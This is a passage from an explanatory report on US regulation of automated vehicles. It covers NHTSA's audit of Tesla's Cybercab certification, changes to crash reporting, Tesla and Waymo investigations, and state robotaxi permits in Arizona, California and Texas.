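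Tesla is also likely to argue that the standards do not apply because the car has no driver. NHTSA rejected a similar argument from Zoox. The order also includes questions about mirrors and about turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

A company officer had to swear that the answers were complete and accurate. NHTSA first set a deadline of September 30. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and the agency gave it until October 30. Tesla responded, but its public file consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

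Companies often ask NHTSA to keep parts of an answer secret. The agency also withheld the attachments to Zoox's 2025 letter, but the letter itself is public, including its legal argument. In an earlier audit, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covered the material it had marked as confidential. This time Tesla marked its entire answer. Test data and engineering drawings may well be trade secrets, but it is harder to see why an explanation of how a car without a brake pedal satisfies a one-sentence rule would be.

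NHTSA had announced no finding against the Cybercab by October 23, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). As of early November, Tesla's one-sentence statement was public, but the agency had published no conclusion. Tesla kept to its plans. On its October earnings call, Moravy said the company aimed to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of the year, and another executive said it was targeting November for a robotaxi service in Dallas.

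### A thousand Cybercabs and the cap

An exemption would have been large enough for the cars Tesla has now. If NHTSA's estimate is right, the fleet would use well under half of one year's allowance:

1,000 ÷ 2,500 = 40 percent

The cap did not force Tesla to certify the Cybercab to start service in Austin. Tesla also had time to apply for an exemption. If it had filed on the same day as Zoox and waited as long for an answer, it would have had permission five weeks before the Austin launch. The application might have taken longer, since Tesla would have had to convince NHTSA that the Cybercab was as safe overall as a compliant car.

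The cap is a serious obstacle to what Tesla wants to do next. A factory making 50 Cybercabs a week would exceed it within a year. Musk's pay plan includes a target of a million robotaxis in commercial service, and at the exemption rate that would take:

1,000,000 ÷ 2,500 = 400 years

Two years of exempt production would give Tesla 5,000 cars, or 0.5 percent of its target. Zoox had 105 vehicles when it received its exemption, about 4 percent of one year's allowance. The limit therefore hardly matters to Zoox, but it would keep Tesla far below its target. That is reason enough for Tesla to avoid the exemption process, whatever Elon Musk's relationship with the president.

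By certifying the Cybercab, Tesla also avoids the conditions that NHTSA attached to Zoox's exemption. Zoox needs operational authorizations, must report data under the terms of the grant, and had to submit its plans to public comment. Its docket contains the owner's manual, a guide for emergency responders and its answers to the agency's questions. Tesla can build any number of Cybercabs under the general rules that apply to every carmaker, as long as its certification remains valid.

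Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) suggests that Tesla is betting that NHTSA will either accept the company's reading of the current rules or finish rewriting them before the disagreement has consequences. A new brake rule would resolve the disagreement for cars Tesla builds afterward, but it would not automatically make the certificates true for cars built under the old rule. If NHTSA decided that those earlier cars did not comply, Tesla could seek an exemption under the interim final rule of July 2026, which allows the agency to exempt vehicles that already exist.

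### How the two companies' treatment compares

NHTSA investigated Tesla's certification faster than it had investigated Zoox's.

| | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Company certifies or deploys | Certified June 30, 2022 | Deployed September 3, 2026 |
| Special order | September 6, 2022 | September 10, 2026 |
| Time to answer | 62 days | 50 days, including the extension |
| Audit query opens | March 3, 2023 | September 3, 2026 |
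| Vehicles in the file at opening | 1 | About 1,000 |
| Result | Closed August 4, 2025, after an exemption | No finding announced by October 23, 2026 |

Even with its extension, Tesla had less time to answer than Zoox. The agency described the purpose of both audits in nearly identical words. Two of the three officials named on the Tesla file, Neil Dold and Otto Matheke, had also worked on Zoox's, so they were in a position to question Zoox's certification under President Biden and Tesla's under President Trump.

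The comparison is imperfect because the agency had more reason to hurry with Tesla, which was carrying the public in a fleet that could grow quickly, while Zoox had certified a single car. Tesla's timeline also starts with the deployment, because the date it certified its first Cybercab is not public. Moravy said on an earnings call before the launch that Tesla had been open with the agency about its plans for years. A critic could ask why officials who knew about the car waited until there were about 1,000 Cybercabs to open an audit.

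The timing of the audit is also evidence that the president was not simply protecting Tesla. Musk and Trump were on good terms in September 2026, when Musk was spending heavily to help Republicans keep Congress. Officials reluctant to upset a friend of the president would have had reason to wait, but they opened the audit on the first day of service. Tesla's shares fell about 6 percent the next day, when the agency announced it. Tesla's Cybercab news that day also disappointed investors (Stan, 2026, *Zoox asked NHTSA for permission and got it*), so the audit explains only part of the fall.

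However, opening an audit does a company little harm if the agency never reaches a conclusion. Tesla kept its cars on the road, as Zoox had done during its own audit. Moravy told investors that Tesla had "a great relationship" with Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, and that he felt the company had a partner at the agency. Executives have an incentive to say such things to shareholders, and a good working relationship is not the same as favorable treatment. Morrison said publicly about the audit that the agency has to make sure companies follow all of its laws.

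The rule changes are poor evidence of favoritism toward Tesla. They would help any company that builds a car without manual controls, and Zoox needed relief from most of the same standards. Robomart, which makes driverless delivery vehicles, has also applied for an exemption. NHTSA was working on adapting its standards to automated vehicles in 2018, during Trump's first term and six years before Musk endorsed him. These facts fit a general belief in deregulation better than a favor to one donor.

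Tesla would nonetheless gain more than its competitors. It wants to mass-produce a car without pedals, while Waymo's current cars have them and Zoox is far below the cap. Only internal records could show whether officials put the brake rule ahead of other overdue work to help Tesla. Zoox is not a neutral comparison, since its owner is one of the largest companies in the world and has lobbyists in Washington.

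How NHTSA closes the audit will be a better test. In 2025 the agency told Zoox that it needed an exemption, and Zoox accepted a cap and federal conditions to get one. If the agency now accepts a similar argument from Tesla without first changing the rule, it will have given Musk's company something it refused a competitor under the same president. There could be a legitimate reason, such as a design feature that Zoox's vehicle lacked, but outsiders would find that hard to check because Tesla's answer is confidential.

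It would be more ambiguous if NHTSA left the audit open until the brake rule is final and then closed it without deciding whether the first Cybercabs complied. The agency never ruled on Zoox's certification either, but Zoox had to get an exemption before the agency closed the file. If NHTSA requires the same of Tesla, the company will be limited to building 2,500 new Cybercabs a year until the new standards take effect.

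## Crash reporting, investigations and recalls

No federal standard covers how well the Cybercab drives, so NHTSA's decision about its certificate will not cover that either. The agency learns about driving mostly from crashes. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems. Before then, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency had few timely sources of crash reports, and those sources varied by manufacturer.

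### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, requires the companies it names (106 as of May 2026) to report certain crashes. A crash can count if the car's automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the driver took over at the last moment. The company must report once it has "notice" of the crash, which can come from the car itself, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not yet checked the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

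NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month. Companies can ask it to withhold three items: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash.

By December 2024 NHTSA had data on more than 2,700 crashes. The agency told Reuters that the data had influenced ten investigations into six companies and nine recalls by four companies (*Trump team wants to scrap car-crash reporting rule that Tesla opposes*). It had also fined Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, $1.5 million for failing to report that one of its cars had hit and dragged a pedestrian.

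### Why Tesla files most of the reports

By January 2025 Tesla had filed more than 1,600 crash reports, covering more than four in five crashes involving driver-assistance systems, according to MPR News. Reuters found that Teslas accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported by mid-October 2024.

Much of the difference in reported crashes between Tesla and other carmakers comes from how companies find out about them. Teslas send data to the company almost immediately. Many other carmakers hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and may not learn that the driver-assistance system was on. If two companies' cars each had 100 crashes, and one company learned of all of them while the other learned of 20, the first would look five times as dangerous. Tesla's count is also higher because it has more cars with these systems and its drivers use them more often.

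Under the order, NHTSA does not collect the number of cars or the miles they travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Tesla's complaint about comparisons between carmakers is therefore fair. But Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Reuters that heavier use may also put Teslas into more situations that the software cannot handle. Tesla's high crash count could partly reflect how crashes are reported and partly a real safety problem.

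Reports made under the order can be useful even though they are a poor basis for ranking companies. An investigator who wants to know whether Teslas often hit parked fire trucks needs many reports about Teslas, but not equally good reports about other brands.

### The recommendation to scrap the order

In December 2024, Reuters reported on a document in which the Trump transition team preparing a 100-day strategy for the auto industry recommended dropping the crash-reporting requirement. The team said the rule made companies report "excessive" data. One of Reuters' sources said that Tesla executives had discussed with Musk the need to push for ending the requirement, and had concluded that this would take a change of administration.

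Reuters could not determine whether Musk had any part in the recommendation. Others might have asked for it, including the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most major carmakers but not Tesla and had also called the requirement burdensome.

*Here are all the ways Tesla could benefit* (Kindy and Slodysko, 2025) points out that an agency's new leaders can quickly end a program that rests on an agency order rather than a law or formal rule. NHTSA could therefore have withdrawn its crash-reporting order without Congress or public comment.

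NHTSA instead issued an amended version on April 24, 2025, while Musk was still working in the government. It took effect on June 16.

### What changed in 2025

The table compares the amended order with the version that NHTSA issued in April 2023.

| Event | 2023 version | 2025 version | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | Report within 1 day, update on day 10 | Report within 5 days, update if there is news | All companies |
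| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report any involvement, even without contact | Report only if a vehicle struck the person | All companies |
| Airbag opens | Report within 5 days | Same | Nobody |
| Tow-away, driver-assistance system | Report within 5 days | No report | Driver-assistance makers, mainly Tesla |
| Tow-away, automated driving system | Report within 5 days | Same | Nobody |
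| Any lesser crash, automated driving system | Report monthly | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or crashed alone | Robotaxi companies such as Waymo |
| No crash that month | Confirm this to NHTSA | No report | Companies with few crashes |
| Two companies responsible for one car | Both report | One reports, unless the other knows something different | Carmakers and their suppliers |

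A summary by the law firm Sidley, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), says the tow-away rule did not change, which is true only for automated driving systems. A tow-away crash involving a driver-assistance system now has to be reported only if it also meets one of the other tests.

If a Tesla on Autopilot brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, Tesla no longer has to report the crash to NHTSA when the car is towed but nobody goes to the hospital and no airbag opens. NHTSA was investigating unexpected braking in Teslas in April 2025, so the change removed a possible source of evidence from an open investigation. Counting the archived reports of driver-assistance crashes that were reported only because a vehicle was towed would give an estimate of how many reports would be lost.

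Robotaxi companies gained mostly from the $1,000 threshold. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which another driver bumped a stationary robotaxi. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, NHTSA acknowledged that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, but it thought reports of minor damage were less likely to lead to action.

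Companies have kept filing crash reports under NHTSA's amended order. The agency expects about 3,704 reports a year on driver-assistance crashes, which it says matches what it has received since the amendment. That is more than all the driver-assistance and automated-driving crashes in its data from 2021 to late 2024, although some crashes produce more than one report. Companies' paperwork should fall by about 39 percent, from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. More than 5,600 of the hours saved come from ending whole categories of paperwork.

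NHTSA also chose to keep the order when it came up for renewal. The White House's Office of Management and Budget has to approve such data collections every three years, and federal law does not oblige anyone to answer one that lacks a valid approval number, so the administration could have let the order lapse quietly. Instead, NHTSA asked the office in May 2026 to reinstate its approval. One commenter had asked NHTSA to stop collecting reports on driver-assistance systems, which would have ended most of Tesla's reporting. NHTSA refused, saying those reports had informed numerous investigations. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential, and most of the other comments also supported an extension. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a formal regulation, which would make it harder for a later administration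 to abolish.

Tesla's executives wanted the order repealed but got only partial relief, which most of the industry shared. The tow-away change is the only one that is more lenient toward Tesla's main product than Waymo's. NHTSA justifies the difference by saying that systems that do all the driving warrant more oversight, and it has applied stricter rules to them since 2021. That is a reasonable argument for different thresholds, but it does not explain why NHTSA stopped collecting reports of driver-assistance tow-aways in 2025 after doing so for years.

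### From complaint to recall

A recall usually follows these steps, although a manufacturer can issue one at any time.

1. NHTSA hears of a problem through an owner's complaint, a crash report or the news. It may also send a team to examine one crash. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), NHTSA has opened nearly 50 of these special crash investigations involving Teslas since 2016. In June 2026 it opened one after a Model 3, reportedly using driver assistance, hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. A member of the public can also file a defect petition, which the agency must evaluate. It usually finds no defect.

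2. Staff open a preliminary evaluation and send the manufacturer questions. Despite its name, this can be a large inquiry. It ends with a closure or an upgrade.

3. In an engineering analysis, staff examine the suspected defect in more depth. NHTSA normally completes one before it seeks a recall.

4. The agency asks the manufacturer to recall the vehicles. Companies usually agree, because refusing could lead to a public hearing and a recall order. All of Tesla's recalls up to February 2025 were voluntary in this sense.

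5. If problems continue after the recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to find out whether the repair worked.

Michael Brooks, who runs the nonprofit Center for Auto Safety, told Kindy and Slodysko that investigations might continue under Trump but would be less likely to end in recalls. "If there isn't a threat of recall, will Tesla do them?" he asked. A company that did not expect NHTSA to order a recall could refuse at the fourth step with little risk. Such leniency would be hard to detect, because the agency could keep opening cases and asking questions.

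### Federal investigations of Tesla's driving software

The Associated Press counted six pending investigations of Tesla's self-driving technology in February 2025. The table lists the main NHTSA cases from before and after Trump's return to office. It leaves out inquiries into single crashes and the Cybercab audit, which concerns equipment rather than software.

| Opened | Subject | Vehicles | Latest known status |
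|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Unexpected braking | 695,000 | Closed July 2, 2026 |
| April 2024 | Whether the 2023 Autopilot recall worked | About 2 million | Open in February 2025 |
| October 17, 2024 | Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | 2.4 million, later 3.2 million | Engineering analysis since March 18, 2026 |
| Early January 2025 | Smart Summon, which moves a car by remote control | About 2.6 million | Closed by April 2026, after software updates |
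| August 2025 | Late crash reports | Not a vehicle defect | Open in March 2026 |
| October 7, 2025 | Traffic violations by Full Self-Driving | 2.9 million | Open in April 2026 |
| Petition under review in October 2026 | Robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | NHTSA deciding whether to investigate |

The Autopilot recall query came out of an earlier investigation that had identified hundreds of crashes and more than a dozen deaths. Tesla responded in 2023 with a software update meant to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024, NHTSA's investigators wrote to Tesla that crashes were continuing and that they could not see a difference between the warnings before and after the update.

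The visibility case is the closest to a possible recall. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, which sun glare, fog and dust can blind. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether Full Self-Driving detects when its cameras are impaired and warns the driver early enough to respond. The agency began with four crashes. When it upgraded the investigation, it was examining nine, one of them fatal, and six more that might be related, according to Electrek, a news site about electric cars. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes the upgrade as a step the agency must take before it can pursue a recall.

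On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, citing Electrek, reported that there were 24 requests, with answers due by August 12. One request covered everything related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". Tesla had started removing radar from its cars in 2021. Another covered 15 marketing statements by Tesla and Musk, and whether they implied more automation than the cars had. Staff who wanted to protect Musk because of his friendship with the president would have had little reason to ask about his statements.

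Crash reports, owners' complaints and news stories helped prompt the traffic-violation case, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla ran a red light and hit another vehicle, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Congress was also pressing the agency. In *Letter to NHTSA on FSD and Railroad Crossings*, Senator Markey's office cited an NBC News report that at least six Tesla owners had experienced crashes or near-collisions at railroad tracks.

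The timing of NHTSA's actions gives mixed evidence about political influence. The reporting audit began during Musk's feud with Trump, as would be expected if politics influenced the agency. But after the two reconciled in September 2025, NHTSA acted both for and against Tesla. It opened the traffic-violation case in October, less than three weeks after the Senate confirmed Jonathan Morrison as administrator, and upgraded the visibility case the following March. It also closed two cases, which helped Tesla. On July 2, 2026, it announced that it was closing the braking case and also sent the questions about visibility. It would be hard to explain both decisions by the state of Musk's relationship with Trump.

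### Waymo's investigations and recalls

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo in May 2024, after reports that its robotaxis had hit objects such as gates and parked cars or broken traffic rules. The agency closed the case in July 2025, after 14 months. Waymo had by then issued several recalls, all of them software updates to cars that it operates itself:

- In February 2024 it recalled 444 vehicles after two robotaxis hit the same pickup truck, which was under tow.
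- In June 2024 it recalled 672 after one hit a telephone pole.
- In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

NHTSA opened a new investigation in October 2025 after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Sidley's *Open for Business* (2025) mentions an NHTSA investigation of an unnamed autonomous operator that was opened solely because of a news report, with no crash or complaint, which fits the school bus case. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the problem in December 2025. In January 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

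NHTSA seems to have investigated Waymo and Tesla at a similar pace. The Waymo evaluation lasted 14 months, the evaluation of Tesla's Smart Summon about 15, and the Tesla visibility evaluation 17 before the agency upgraded it. The agency also opened cases on both companies in October 2025, so if officials were protecting Tesla, they were not doing it by investigating only Waymo.

The comparison is less informative about outcomes, because the legal and practical questions differ. When a robotaxi breaks a traffic law, the company was doing the driving and can change the software in its whole fleet. When a Tesla on Full Self-Driving runs a red light, Tesla can argue that the driver should have stopped the car. NHTSA then has to show that the system's warnings or design were inadequate, which takes more evidence. Tesla can't make that argument about its robotaxis, so the school-zone petition will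 allow a closer comparison. If NHTSA opens a full investigation of a Waymo based on a video but rejects a well-documented petition about Tesla, that difference would need an explanation.

### Counting new investigations

How active NHTSA looks in 2025 depends on the months counted. Sidley counted only one new investigation of any company in the administration's first two months. It counted 28 from the second half of March through November, compared with 21 in the same period of 2024. The 28 were 17 preliminary evaluations, four engineering analyses, four recall queries, one audit query, one case about crash reporting and one defect petition. Three of the 28 concerned automated or assisted driving.

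*As Recalls Slow & Rulemaking Stalls* (2025), by another law firm, Reinhart, described a slowdown at NHTSA, which opened eight investigations in the first quarter of 2025, half of them before Trump took office, compared with 19 in the same quarter of 2024. Recalls also fell, from 271 in the last quarter of 2024 to 222 in the first quarter of 2025, but manufacturers start many recalls themselves, so that drop is weaker evidence of a change at the agency.

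Both accounts are accurate. Reinhart's count stops at the end of March, just as the pace picked up, while Sidley's larger number leaves out the quiet start. Putting the two together gives a rough total for January through November. Reinhart counted four investigations under the new administration by March 31 and Sidley counted one by the middle of the month, so about three of Sidley's 28 also appear in Reinhart's total:

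8 + 28 − 3 = 33 investigations in 2025

For 2024, the same method gives 19 + 21 = 40, minus any of the 19 that NHTSA opened in the second half of March, which are counted twice. If it opened the 19 at an even rate, about three overlap and the total is about 37. NHTSA therefore probably opened slightly fewer investigations in those 11 months of 2025 than a year earlier, and the busy summer and autumn did not quite make up for the slow winter. The difference would disappear if seven of the 19 dated from late March.

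The early pause was probably not a favor to Tesla, because it affected every company. The new administration had frozen rulemaking and was dismissing staff across the government. Reinhart found it hard to say what had caused the downturn. Sidley suggests the recovery came because career employees usually decide which cases to start, although political appointees sign off on them. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had said at his confirmation hearing that he did not plan to shut down prominent investigations already under way.

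### How long investigations last and how they end

A count of new cases gives the same weight to a faulty seat-belt warning and to software in 2.9 million cars. It also does not show whether anyone worked on a case afterward, so an agency could look active and satisfy its critics by opening many investigations that it never pursues. More useful evidence is how quickly staff ask questions, how long cases last, and how many end with the company fixing something.

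The Tesla cases look active on the first measure. NHTSA sent Tesla questions in the traffic-violation case eight weeks after opening it (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025) and later held a series of meetings with the company. The visibility case moved more slowly. NHTSA sent the July 2026 questions three and a half months after upgrading the case and 20 months after opening it.

The braking investigation is the clearest example of delay. It lasted about four years, compared with the usual 4 to 18 months, and never got past the preliminary stage. More than half of it took place under President Biden, whose relations with Musk were poor, so political favor is a weak explanation for the delay. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). For the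 last year of the investigation, however, Tesla no longer had to report one kind of crash that could have demonstrated a hazard.

NHTSA learned of four incidents in which Tesla's Smart Summon feature failed to detect posts or parked cars, and criticized Tesla for not reporting them. It closed its investigation after Tesla updated the software, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Some of the changes were meant to reduce errors caused by snow or condensation on the cameras.

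One of the two closed Tesla investigations ended with a fix. In the inspector general's 2011 review, 34 of 65 investigations ended in a recall or other action by the manufacturer, so Tesla's results so far are about average. Two cases are far too few to detect favoritism, and the most serious Tesla investigations are still open.

How NHTSA's investigations end will also affect people who sue Tesla. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died in 2019 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit her beside a Florida road. Her family's lawyer told a judge that the family might well have dropped its lawsuit if NHTSA had not found a defect in Autopilot. A closed investigation can save a company more than the cost of a recall, because some injured people will then decide not to sue.

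## State permits and the proposals for one federal rule

A state can stop a driverless taxi service without showing that the vehicle has a defect, so company leaders who want to launch one have reason to build ties with governors as well as presidents. Governors also compete for the jobs these companies bring.

### Google and the first state laws

In June 2011 Nevada became the first place in the world to pass a law for automated cars, after Google lobbied for one. The law put the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in charge of setting safety standards and deciding where companies could test. David Estrada, a lawyer at Google's research laboratory, Google X, worked on the first rules in Nevada, Florida and California. Governor Jerry Brown signed California's law in September 2012 at Google's headquarters in Mountain View.

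California's law on self-driving cars left the details to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In December 2015 the DMV published draft rules that required a licensed driver and manual controls in every self-driving car. Google, which was then testing a small car designed to work without a steering wheel or pedals, said it was gravely disappointed. California did not let companies apply to run cars with nobody inside until 2018.

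### Uber in Arizona

Doug Ducey, a Republican, became governor of Arizona in January 2015. About a month later he met a senior vice president of Uber, according to Gizmodo. That August he signed an executive order telling state agencies to support the testing and operation of self-driving vehicles on public roads. Arizona did not make companies apply for a permit or report their crashes to the state.

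California did require a permit. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without one, arguing that it needed none because an employee sat behind the wheel and supervised. In effect, Uber wanted the cars regulated as lightly as driver-assistance systems. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of the 16 cars on December 21. The next day Uber sent cars to Arizona by truck, and a spokesperson said the company was excited to have Ducey's support, as Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*. Ducey welcomed the cars at the state capitol and told reporters that "Arizona does want Uber", according to the Phoenix television station 12 News.

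In March 2018, ten days after an Uber car killed a pedestrian, The Guardian's *Arizona governor and Uber kept self-driving program secret, emails reveal* (2018) described messages between Uber and Governor Ducey's office showing that his staff had worked closely with the company. According to the Phoenix station ABC15, Uber began testing on Arizona's public roads in August 2016 without informing the public.

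The evidence of secrecy is weaker than the evidence of a close relationship. 12 News obtained several dozen emails through its own records request and called the relationship cozy, but found that the secrecy claim rested largely on one email that an Uber executive sent in August 2016. Ducey's spokesman, Patrick Ptak, called the allegation "100 percent false", according to VOA. He pointed to an Arizona newspaper article from that month that mentioned self-driving cars were already on the state's roads. The line that Gizmodo quotes from the article does not name Uber, so a reader of that line could have learned about the tests without learning who was running them.

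Even if Uber had announced every test, no state official would have had to check its safety procedures first. On March 1, 2018, Ducey went further and signed an order allowing cars to drive with nobody inside. Companies only had to state in writing that their vehicles met certain conditions.

On March 18, an Uber test car, a Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone.

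Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days later, on March 26, as Korosec (2018) reported in *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*. In May the company closed its Arizona testing operation.

The safety board finished its investigation in November 2019. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The board recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application before testing, including a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts review the applications.

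Maricopa County prosecutors passed the criminal case to neighboring Yavapai County because their office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. Yavapai prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The Arizona case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture than any federal decision about Tesla, at least on harm to the public, because crash investigators named weak state oversight as a factor in a death. Uber wanted light rules, and its executives had access to Ducey before he signed the first order.

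There is less evidence that Uber caused the policy. Ducey's orders applied to every company, and Waymo tested in the Phoenix suburbs on the same terms. A governor who disliked regulation and wanted California's business might have signed the same orders without meeting anyone from Uber. The relationship also did not protect Uber after someone died, since Ducey suspended its testing and let its competitors continue.

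### California's permits and the Cruise suspension

California approves robotaxi services in stages. The DMV issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, meaning use by the public. Companies that test must carry $5 million in insurance, report collisions within ten days, and report each year how often a human had to take over. A company that wants to carry paying passengers must also get permission from the Public Utilities Commission. Nuro, a delivery company, received the first deployment permit in December 2020. Cruise and Waymo followed in September 2021.

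A company has to persuade officials at both agencies. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although the city's fire and transportation officials objected. John Reynolds, one of the three commissioners who voted yes, had been a lawyer at Cruise before Governor Gavin Newsom appointed him. The other two did not have that background, so the vote is weak evidence of favoritism.

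On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, less than 11 weeks after the commission's vote. It said the cars were not safe for the public to use and the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had at first shown officials video only up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

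The department could act within weeks because Cruise needed its continuing permission to operate. NHTSA, which had no permit to withdraw, opened an investigation the same month. Cruise recalled its software in November, and federal regulators fined the company for incomplete crash reports in 2024.

California's DMV also acted against Tesla, accusing it in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department accepted the findings in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. It dropped the suspension in February 2026 because Tesla had stopped using the Autopilot name in the state. The Justice Department had started investigating similar statements about a year before the DMV filed its case, but had charged nobody by April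 2025.

When Tesla started a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2025, it used human drivers and an ordinary charter permit because it did not have California's permission to carry the public in driverless cars.

Cities in California cannot withhold permits for self-driving vehicles because they do not issue them. After traffic jams on July 4, 2026, and malfunctions during a power outage, San Francisco took its complaints about Waymo to the federal government, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*.

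### Texas and Tesla's first robotaxis

A 2017 Texas law barred cities from regulating automated vehicles and let companies run them without a state permit if the vehicles met a few conditions. Tesla moved its headquarters to Austin in 2021 and chose the city for its first robotaxi service. A group of Democratic state legislators asked the company to wait until September 2025, when a stricter law would take effect. Governor Greg Abbott signed that law on June 20, and Tesla began carrying passengers two days later, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

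The new law requires a company to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries people or goods commercially with no human driver. The company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data, stop safely if the system fails, and meet federal safety standards. It must also give emergency responders a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The department can suspend or revoke the authorization of a company whose vehicles endanger the public. It began enforcing the requirement in late May 2026, so Tesla's service ran for 11 months under the older, looser rules.

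ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles in Texas* (2026) discusses the law alongside recent incidents in Houston involving Waymo. One car tried to enter a carpool lane in the wrong direction in March, and another drove into floodwater in April.

| | Arizona, 2015 to early 2018 | California | Texas, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing with a human on board | Nothing | Permit | Nothing |
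| Before driverless passenger service | Not addressed until March 2018, then a written statement | Separate permits for testing and deployment, and another for carrying passengers | One authorization, based on the company's own statements |
| Who can stop the service | The governor and the transportation department | The DMV or the Public Utilities Commission | The Texas DMV |

Texas added a permit in the month of Tesla's launch, which suggests that officials were not trying to please the company. But the permit is easy to get because, as with federal self-certification, the department relies on the company's word at the start and can act later.

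Because Texas requires self-driving vehicles to meet federal standards, the dispute over the Cybercab's missing pedals also affects its authorization there. If NHTSA found that the car does not comply, Texas would have a reason to withdraw the authorization. If NHTSA leaves the question open, state officials have Tesla's certificate and no federal finding against it. A company with influence in Washington could therefore benefit in Texas without asking the state for anything.

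### Why companies want one rule

Preemption would replace some of these separate permissions with a federal rule. On an earnings call in October 2024, Musk called for a federal approval process and complained that going state by state was "incredibly painful." Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, told Lee that being unable to sell the cars in California is an obstacle if Musk wants to sell them nationally.

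How much differing state rules burden a company depends on its business. A robotaxi that stays within Phoenix is not subject to Nevada's law. Its owner has to win approval once in each market, which takes time and legal fees but does not affect the car's design. A truck that drives from Texas to California is subject to several sets of rules in one trip. A privately owned self-driving car has the same problem, because its owner may take it anywhere.

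Tesla therefore has more to gain from preemption than Waymo. It hopes to make cars it has already sold driverless with a software update, and owners would be disappointed if the feature stopped working at a state line. By April 2026, 26 states allowed full deployment, so much of the problem is in the other 24 and in states with demanding permits, especially California.

### The 2017 bills

Congress came close to preempting state rules before Musk had any tie to a president that could explain it. The SELF DRIVE Act would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving vehicles. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 54–0 on July 27, 2017 (Carrier Management, 2017), and the full House passed it by voice vote on September 6.

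The Senate Commerce Committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, on October 4. The advocacy group Transportation for America objected to the word "performance", according to Route Fifty's *Senate Committee Approves Automated Vehicle Bill* (2017). The word could cover almost anything a car does on the road, so if a city restricted robotaxis near a school because they drove badly around children, a company could argue that the city was regulating performance.

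The Senate never voted on the bill, which expired at the end of 2018. Several Democrats held it back because they thought it did too little for safety and for the right of injured people to sue. The fatal Tempe crash happened while they were blocking the bill, and they could cite it in support of their position.

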